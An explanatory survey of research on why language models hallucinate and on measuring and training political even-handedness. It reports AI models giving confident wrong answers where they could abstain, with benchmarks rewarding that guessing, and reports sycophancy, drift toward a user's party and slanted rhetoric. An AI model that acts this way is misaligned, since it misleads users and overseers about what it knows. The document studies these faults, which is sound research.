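Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to other errors by comparing two tasks, generating a valid statement and recognizing one. Their recognition test contains equal shares of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and errors picked at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take the test. If there are *E* plausible errors, the researchers count a statement as "accepted" when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. They then prove that

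error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in recognition − V/E − δ

where *V* is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration: the gap between the probability that the model gives to all accepted statements together and the share of real text that they make up.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the model accepts 10% of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/*E*, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model generates. Suppose it also rejects valid statements that make up 20% of real text. If the model is calibrated, 20% of its own output must also be rejected statements. Valid statements can make up only a small part of that 20%, at most *V*/*E* of all output, because each has a probability of 1/*E* or less. The rest must be errors. The model therefore generates errors nearly 30% of the time, almost twice its average error rate of 15% on the recognition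 test.

Birthdays fit this argument well because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. For arbitrary facts of this kind, with *N* training examples, the bound becomes

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear once and *N* is 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated base model would then give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient training method can produce a calibrated model with an error rate close to the share of facts that appear once, so the bound can't be much higher for this kind of fact.

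### Which models the bound applies to

The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors, that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, that the facts follow no pattern and that the model is calibrated. The first assumption favours the model, since errors in the text would add to its own. *Innovation* (2026) examines the second assumption. It finds that one version of the original bound sets no limit once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless a further assumption is made about how probable the unseen facts are.

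The most important factor is calibration, which pretraining encourages because a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss simply by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

The argument doesn't depend on attention or on predicting one word at a time. The probability of a document is the product of its next-word probabilities, so the same bound would apply to a model that produced whole documents at once, if it fitted the same text equally well. This agrees with Sadi and colleagues' finding that removing attention made no visible difference on obscure facts.

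A model's architecture causes errors when it can't represent a pattern in the data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which sees only the previous two words. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it has no way to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time across the "she" and "he" versions of the sentence. A modern example is DeepSeek-V3, which repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. Models of this kind receive the word in chunks such as "D" and "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Step-by-step reasoning helped with this error, which more facts in the training data would not have fixed, but it can't supply a birthday that the model never saw.

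A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models".

Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough to prevent false answers. A calibrated model would use the phrase about as often as the people who wrote the text did, but the questions they couldn't answer differ from the ones the model can't answer correctly. Post-training avoids this problem because it can reward the model for abstaining on the questions it would get wrong.

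### What "inevitable" means for any computable model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the broader claim that no language model a computer can run will be free of hallucination, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. Their proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

The proof begins with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of every possible question. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model. Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If they instead define the correct answer to each question as different from the answers of all models up to that number, every model is wrong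 on infinitely many questions.

"Inevitable" therefore means that for any model there is some conceivable set of correct answers that its own answers don't match. Xu and colleagues construct that set to contradict the models, so the proof can't show that a model will be wrong about birthdays or drug doses, or how often it will be wrong about anything. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates the self-reference involved with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model can't generate.

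*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and correctly stresses that larger models can't escape it. But even an infinite number of failures may be vanishingly rare among the questions people ask. One reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), makes this point and notes that computers are very useful even though there are uncountably many functions they can't compute.

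The proof covers every program that turns text into text, so it isn't evidence of a flaw specific to neural networks. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and that their theorem doesn't apply to a model with an outside source of knowledge, such as a database.

A more practical argument is about computing time. A list of all strings of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet has 2ⁿ entries, so a model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of *n* can't finish it when *n* is large. Fine-tuning can't remove this limit, but the model could say that the list is too long instead of presenting a wrong one as complete.

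### The reversal curse and left-to-right prediction

The reversal curse more plausibly comes from the way a model predicts text. A model that has learned "Alice's child is Bob" may be unable to name Bob's parent, because left-to-right training never teaches it to predict "Alice" from "Bob". Models trained to fill in hidden words did much better in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments.

Diffusion language models, which also learn by filling in hidden words, offer another test. They write by starting from a fully masked text and filling it in over several steps, in any order. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained tiny one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its uppercase partner. They then put the uppercase letter first and asked for the lowercase one. The models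 below all scored at least 97% in the order they were trained on. The table gives their accuracy in percent in the reverse order.

| One-layer model | Sequences of 10 | Sequences of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Diffusion, absolute positions | 11.5 | 27.8 |
| Diffusion, relative positions (RoPE) | 43.1 | 55.7 |
| Diffusion, relative positions (ALiBi) | 99.8 | 99.5 |

The three diffusion models have the same training objective and differ only in how the network represents word order, yet their accuracy at length 10 ranges from 11.5% to 99.8%. The left-to-right model followed GPT-2, which uses absolute positions, so the fairest comparison is with the first diffusion model. In that comparison, switching to diffusion explains only a small part of the improvement.

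Jeon and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the influence of a visible word B on a hidden word A into two factors:

influence of B on A = attention to B × stored evidence that B supports A

Training on "[hidden] is B" strengthens the stored evidence. With relative positions, word order affects only the attention, so the model can use the same evidence when the question is "B is [hidden]". With absolute positions, the evidence depends on B's position, and much less of it carries over.

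This is compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the models store a fact and its reverse separately. A diffusion model learns to recover A from B when A is hidden during training, and it can then do the same in a different word order without working out the reverse fact from the original.

The effect also appears in full-sized models. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model LLaDA on statements about parents and children in one order only, the probability it gave to correct reversed answers rose steadily, though it stayed below the probability for the original order. Their theory covers only one-layer models and doesn't predict when a model will treat a one-way relation as if it worked both ways.

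The reversal curse therefore results partly from the training objective and partly from the architecture, and it limits which facts a model can retrieve. But a model that can't retrieve the name of Bob's parent can still answer "I don't know." Whether it invents a name instead depends largely on its post-training.

### How grading rewards a guess

Many post-training methods reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that so much of it remains because developers choose between models using tests that mark each response as right or wrong. On these tests, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

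"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the model is 60% sure, guessing has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, which deducts nothing for a wrong answer, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6, so the model should answer.

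| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for a guess at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right or wrong) | 0 | +0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for abstaining, so a model can score higher by guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining.

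In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple remedy for hallucination: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

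The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful remedy, but not that they caused these models to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Training the same model with different rewards gives more direct evidence about the cause.

### Correcting facts or training a model to abstain

The most targeted fix for a false answer is to teach the model the right one, but there are too many facts for this to work well as a general policy. If a million people's birthdays appear in the training text and 200,000 of those appear only once, correcting the model on a thousand of these leaves 199,000 uncorrected. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucination at first but later increased it. Edits to individual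 facts can also interfere with one another as they accumulate.

Kalai and colleagues contrast hallucination with a much narrower fault, starting too many replies with "Certainly". One test is enough to catch that habit, and removing it hardly affects other scores. Training a model to stop guessing, however, lowers its accuracy on most benchmarks. Giving the model a search engine reduces the number of facts it has to remember, but it still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

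Training a model to abstain targets guessing directly, so developers don't have to list the facts the model lacks. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes two established methods. In R-Tuning, the developer checks which training questions the model answers correctly, then uses supervised fine-tuning to train it on each question with the right answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for abstaining.

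The adjustable reward for abstaining works like the confidence threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, a model with probability *p* of being right expects 2*p* − 1 points from answering. It should therefore answer when *p* is above 50% if abstaining earns 0, and only above 75% if abstaining earns 0.5. The 75% threshold matches the rule that charges 3 points for an error. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found across several models and datasets that changing this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Because the architecture stays the same, this supports the claim that post-training rewards affect how much a model guesses.

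Fixed rewards can also teach a model to abstain from questions it could learn to answer. TruthRL and similar methods sample a group of responses to the same question and make those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose that early in training six of eight responses are wrong, with a reward of −1 each, and two are abstentions, with a reward of 0. The average is −0.75, so the abstentions score above it and become more likely. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that question. *KARL* (2026) observed this "abstention trap" in Llama-3.1-8B and found that it prevented gains in accuracy and could even lower accuracy.

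*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the value of abstaining during training instead of using a fixed reward. It uses the model's several attempts at each question to estimate whether the model knows the answer. The method kept the model's original accuracy and beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets. That is only slightly more than half, so the improvement may not carry over to a new kind of question.

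It is also unclear how much of this requires training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that TruthRL's gains depend on its own data, answer checker and settings. It compares training with two options that don't retrain the model, which are asking for caution in the prompt and choosing which of the model's answers to release. A model that abstains well may still flatter its users, since Ying and colleagues found that sycophantic lies have a largely separate internal representation.

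### Recovering honesty after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for a particular task can stop it from admitting when it doesn't know an answer. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether such a model can no longer recognize the questions it can't answer or has only stopped saying so. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the model invented answers to unanswerable questions far more often.

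Two results suggest that the fine-tuned model still distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones. First, training it on examples of "I don't know" restored much of the lost honesty within 60 weight updates. Second, linear probes fitted before fine-tuning could still separate the two kinds of question well using the fine-tuned model's activations, so the model's internal representation of the distinction had barely changed.

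Shi and colleagues used this to design a repair that takes few resources. They looked for neurons that mattered for honest refusals but not for the new task, in the layers where fine-tuning had changed such neurons most. They reset these neurons to their earlier values and made a small correction so that the neurons would work with the rest of the network. The table compares this repair with three kinds of training on "I don't know" examples. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, averaged over five benchmarks.

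| Method | Examples used | Refusal gap (points) | HotpotQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no repair | – | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | 33.4 | 27.1 |
| DPO | 5,000 | 37.4 | 29.0 |
| ORPO, another form of preference training | 9,000 | 39.9 | 29.6 |
| Resetting neurons | 256 | 42.6 | 30.3 |

The refusal gap is a better measure than the F1 score, because a model can get a fairly high F1 score by catching unanswerable questions even if it also refuses many answerable ones. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 score of 67 out of 100. When the researchers mixed "I don't know" examples into the original fine-tuning, the model's F1 score was also about 67 on three of the benchmarks, but its average refusal gap was less than 6 points.

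Resetting neurons changed 20% of the model's parameters and took under four minutes. The choice of neurons explains only part of the method's success, since resetting randomly chosen neurons with the same correction still gave a gap of 36.3 points. The method also requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

The probes and several of the benchmarks use flawed questions, such as ones with a false premise or an invented concept. These flaws may be easier for a model to detect than a forgotten fact, such as a real person's birthday. Still, for the faults they tested, Shi and colleagues give good evidence that fine-tuning suppressed the refusals without removing the knowledge behind them. They didn't test whether the repair survives another round of fine-tuning.

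### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The personal blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) lists these rates as of June 2026: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2.

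DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are both very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token, about 49 billion and 40 billion respectively. Their designs differ in other ways, but architecture seems unlikely to explain a gap between 94% and 28%. Differences in post-training are a more likely cause, although the benchmark can't confirm this.

Voss reports that by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then unreleased, had a rate of 4.2% on a revised version of the benchmark. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Without that minimum, a model that refused every question would have the lowest rate, zero. If the rate is still defined the same way, a model with a 4.2% rate that answers half of the questions correctly would give wrong answers to about 2 in every 100 and abstain on the other 48. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate,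 it would give 47 wrong answers. Because the benchmark was revised, the 4.2% may not be directly comparable with the June figures.

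## Political even-handedness on contested questions

A developer can correct a false birthday by looking up the date, but can't look up whether a country should admit more immigrants or restrict abortion. Before training a model to handle such questions fairly, the developer has to choose a standard of fairness, such as equal help for opposing requests, a midpoint between two positions, or adherence to the established facts. Each standard leads to a different test, and a model can pass one and fail another.

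### Balance, neutrality, refusal and accuracy

Suppose a user asks, "Are humans the main cause of recent global warming, and should my country tax carbon?" A balanced answer gives opposing views on both questions similar space and care. A neutral answer takes no side on either question. A refusal treats all sides equally because it helps none of them. An accurate answer says yes to the first question, because the evidence is overwhelming, then explains what economists know about carbon taxes and leaves the user to weigh the costs against the benefits.

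Being accurate and appearing non-partisan conflict when a user asks a language model whether humans are the main cause of global warming. Giving equal space to the view that they are not would be false balance, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines as presenting a consensus view and a fringe view as equally valid. But in the United States, belief in human-caused warming divides along party lines, so some users will take the accurate answer as partisan.

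Some evidence suggests that accuracy and political lean are hard to separate in training. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, which found that training models to be truthful made them lean left. If the facts in current disputes favour one side more often, a developer who removes the lean will also remove some accuracy. The lean could equally come from the choice of statements in the truthfulness data. Questions with known answers can help distinguish these explanations. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) uses economic questions for which peer-reviewed research has established whether an effect is positive or negative. If a model's wrong answers to such questions mostly favour one side, accuracy cannot explain that lean.

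In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This rule is reasonable for the carbon question, but people also disagree about where a consensus exists.

### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness in November 2025, during what Fortune (2025) described as the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The test applies one standard, equal treatment, to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches one topic from opposing sides, and the tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence.

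One of Anthropic's examples concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Suppose one request in the pair asks for the case for the Democrats' policies and the other asks for the case for the Republicans'. The model answers the first with three detailed paragraphs and the second with a few bullet points. A second model then grades the responses on three measures:

- Even-handedness compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two responses. This pair would do badly.
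- Opposing perspectives records whether a response acknowledges the other side, for example with a sentence beginning "however".
- Refusals records whether the model declined to help. It helped both users here, though one much less.

The refusal measure is necessary because a model that declines both requests has still treated them equally. None of the three measures assesses factual accuracy, so two equally detailed essays with equally false statistics could pass. Where the evidence favours one side, requiring similarly strong evidence for both sides may penalize a model that reports the evidence faithfully.

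Anthropic's first even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic considered the top four about equal. It ran the Claude, Grok and Llama models with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training.

### How much depends on the grader

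Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all six models, including itself. It agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness on 92% of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other 85% of the time. Because most pairs pass, much of this agreement could be due to chance. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where Claude and GPT-5 disagreed as graders on a sample of 250 prompts. The gap was largest for Llama 4's responses. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only said that the issue was complex and people held different views. It also passed pairs in which both responses were helpful but one was better argued. Claude marked both kinds as uneven. This is a disagreement about what fairness requires, so a more careful grader wouldn't resolve it.

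Newer Claude models score about the same as the old ones. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Phan and colleagues used the same public prompts to test models from several companies in the spring of 2026, with these results in percent:

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91 | 37 | 8 |
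| GPT-5.5 | 90 | 37 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 42 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82 | 27 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53 | 30 | 10 |

Opus 4.7 scored five points lower here than in Anthropic's own test, possibly because of a different grader or a missing system prompt. Those differences may also explain part of the drop from Grok 4's 96% to Grok 4.3's 53%, but a real change in the model seems likely too. Anthropic says the later Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. That may not be an improvement when someone asks for only one side of a debate.

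GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored 90% on Anthropic's test, but on a stricter test by Phan and colleagues they scored 38.0% and 39.3% for consistent rhetoric. The stricter test used 50 pairs of political counterparts, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and asked models to argue that each was good, bad, right or wrong. A grader then looked for 38 techniques that can slant an answer, including loaded words, selective caveats and uneven demands for proof. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam. Anthropic had already warned that adding criteria makes any model less likely to pass.

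### OpenAI's measure of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral question on immigration, the user asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military.

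GPT-5 Thinking grades each response separately, from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that, and refusing without good reason.

OpenAI's method doesn't compare responses with each other, so it can catch a model that inflames angry liberals and angry conservatives to the same degree. Anthropic's even-handedness score could miss this fault because the model treats both groups equally. However, OpenAI's scores depend on the company's own idea of an objective answer, and even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate that idea didn't get a bias score of zero.

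OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did in all the models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but that total includes answers to requests for recipes and code. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

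Tests that use a single prompt with no history also miss the effect of ChatGPT's memory. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 American users ask election questions in their own accounts just before the November midterms, with memory on and off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The effect was small, and ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But it was in the same direction as in the sycophancy studies, where a profile of the user increased agreement.

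### Instructions and character traits

Anthropic's system prompt tells Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, use neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Anthropic says these instructions can make a substantial difference but aren't foolproof. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models, and many users trusted the models more when a prompt asked for neutrality.

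Phan and colleagues measured the side effects of Anthropic's instructions on Opus 4.7. The score for consistent rhetoric rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but the score for helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed. The model had become more balanced largely by giving partial help where it had previously given full help.

Unlike an instruction, character training changes the model's weights. Anthropic writes traits in the first person and uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that come closer to them. One trait, in use since early 2024, is to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Most of the traits describe a general manner rather than particular topics, so character training is closer to a general method than correcting many individual answers about healthcare would be. Claude's constitution includes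 the same principle of even-handedness.

Anthropic's published scores don't show how well the traits work, because the company tested Claude with both the traits and the system prompt and gave no results for a version trained without the traits. Another trait is that Claude doesn't see it as its place to push people to challenge their perspectives. Although this trait also calls for objective data, a model could learn from it to leave a user's political mistakes uncorrected, which would be sycophancy. Researchers could test for this by having users misstate political facts to the trained model and counting how often it corrects them.

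### Rewarding consistent answers

Phan and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B with two kinds of reward, using about 500 prompts for each. One rewards direct and substantial help. The other rewards balance, judged against one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample answer on the same topic. An answer midway between the samples earns the most, and the researchers multiply this by a second score:

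reward = balance × helpfulness

The score multiplies balance by helpfulness, so a perfectly balanced refusal scores zero. Training needs both because a model trained only for balance learns to hedge, while one trained only for helpfulness adopts whatever slant the prompt suggests.

Training raised the model's even-handedness on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%, above every commercial model in the table. The test is a fair held-out one because Anthropic's prompts differ considerably from the training prompts. Training also made the model more even-handed on a very different task, in which it chose between outcomes affecting different numbers of people from different groups. The researchers used these choices to estimate how many lives in one group the model treated as equal to one life in another. For racial groups, the typical ratio fell from about 38:1 to about 3:1.

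The method's weakness is that the midpoint between the two samples may not be neutral. If the left-leaning sample is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, an answer halfway between them will lean right, and the training will reward it as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked the samples for this imbalance, but a model wrote all of them, and the team didn't compare them with samples written by people.

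This training also works against another of Anthropic's traits, avoiding rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views. It reduced the share of requests that Qwen3-14B refused in Anthropic's test from 4% to zero. Developers who worry about mass-produced propaganda might not welcome that change, though it would suit those who want a model to argue any side well.

### Training with labels on biased data

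Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) asked in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* whether a model can learn to be even-handed when all its training examples are slanted. They generated 3,240 pairs of political requests and had a model answer each request from one of four perspectives: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. They then fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first was trained on only the requests and answers. The second version's training data also included a label with the perspective behind each answer. The third version's data included the same labels in random order, to check whether extra text in the prompt alone made a difference.

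At test time, the researchers used the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. They hoped that a model that had learned to connect labels with slant would infer how to respond to the new one. They used 1,350 pairs from Anthropic's test and repeated the training with five random seeds.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Even-handedness (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0 | 8.7 |
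| Biased answers, no labels | 49.8 | 3.8 |
| Biased answers, shuffled labels | 49.4 | 3.5 |
| Biased answers, correct labels | 64.8 | 0.5 |

The shuffled labels made no difference, so the improvement came from matching each label to its answer. But fine-tuning on slanted answers had lowered the model's score by 32.2 points, and correct labels restored only 15.0. A developer with a choice would do better to leave out the biased data. The method is more useful when every available source of feedback is flawed in a way the developer can describe.

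Harris and colleagues caution that the grader may have favoured a familiar style, because it and the model that wrote the answers are both Claude models. This matters less when comparing the three fine-tuned versions, which all learned from the same answers. The training requests also covered the same broad categories and types of task as the test, so the result shows generalisation to a new label more than to new situations.

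The team tried the same idea on sycophancy, rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for agreeing with users' answers to one-digit sums. With a label describing a strict evaluator, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for the version without labels. However, three of the nine training runs showed no real improvement.

### Where political stances come from

Several studies have found that language models tend to take left-leaning positions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) looked for a matching lean in the training data of three open models. The researchers used two language models to classify large samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

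| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.29 |
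| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 preference training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The post-training data had the strongest skew but also the smallest share of political content. The true ratios may be higher, because the sorting models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

The researchers then compared the data's positions with the models' on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They measured the models' positions using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement to each model in 72 forms and sampled 30 answers to each form. To measure the data's position on a policy, they subtracted the number of documents opposing it from the number supporting it, then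 divided by the total of both.

The correlation between model and dataset averaged 0.88 across all pairings. Only Pythia's correlation, 0.66, was not statistically significant, because the model gave so many invalid answers. For Olmo 3, the correlation with its main pretraining data was already 0.92 in the base model and rose to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. The political lean therefore seems to be present before any training on rated answers.

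Ceron and colleagues say that these correlations don't establish cause. Each is calculated from only eight data points. The pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's positions would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. The match therefore can't show which text, if any, shaped the model's views. To find out, researchers would have to change the text and train again, and *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a general method for such experiments.

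*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B further training on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. It then measured how readily each version of the model shifted toward the views of simulated users in a debate. The original model and the Wikipedia version were more receptive to users on the left, while the Grokipedia version was more receptive to users on the right. Further training on political text can therefore cause a lean, though this doesn't show that pretraining text caused the original model's lean.

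### What post-training does to a political lean

Tam (2026) argues in *The Neutral Mask* that post-training hides partisanship without removing it. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. It also called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The Instruct model described the foundation from the outside and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion question.

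Tam also measured the models' activations along a direction that separates the tweets of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The scores for the 84 sentences spanned a range more than four times as wide in the base model as in the Instruct model. Tam had fitted the direction to the Instruct model, so the base model's scores are hard to interpret. But in earlier work, pushing the Instruct model along this direction made its text more partisan, so the model still had partisan structure that could affect its output. This resembles the finding that fine-tuning can suppress a model's "I don't know" without removing the knowledge behind it.

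The balance in Tam's Instruct model seems to conflict with the left-leaning stances that Ceron and colleagues found after post-training. The question format may explain the difference. A model that has to agree or disagree with a statement can't set out both sides, so its answer shows which way it leans when forced to choose. Tam suggests that this format could have produced the left lean in earlier studies. That may be too generous to the models, since a lean that appears only in forced choices would still matter in a product that uses the model to score essays or rank news stories.

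### Other countries and other languages

Anthropic's test mainly covers American politics, and OpenAI began with American English. Results from elsewhere are fairly reassuring on the surface. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) covers about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the six models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. In *Polistemics* (2026), models scored 94% to 99% for even-handedness between German parties when they had good information, but the gaps grew when the information was poor. When the relevant information was missing, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its score for the other parties.

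Changing the language has a larger effect than changing the model. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral ones on a scale between them. The average position of the neutral passages is the model's neutral point. Because each model's own passages define both ends of its scale, the method doesn't require anyone to decide where the political centre lies.

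Differences between the ten prompts used for each combination accounted for 88% of the total variation in the neutral point, and the other 12% was systematic. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation (about 7% of the total), and the choice of model accounted for 12% (between 1% and 2% of the total). A test with one wording per topic would therefore provide very little information about a model in any language.

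Translation could explain some of the language effect, because each language had only one set of translated phrases. To estimate how much, Amayuelas and colleagues swapped near-synonyms within a language. This moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Wording may therefore account for much of the language effect, but probably not all of it.

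The researchers also graded 12,318 pairs in Anthropic's style and found 14.5% uneven. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, and the better response was usually the one supporting the position. Two other graders were more lenient, one passing 97.2% of pairs, but they agreed on which topics were worst.

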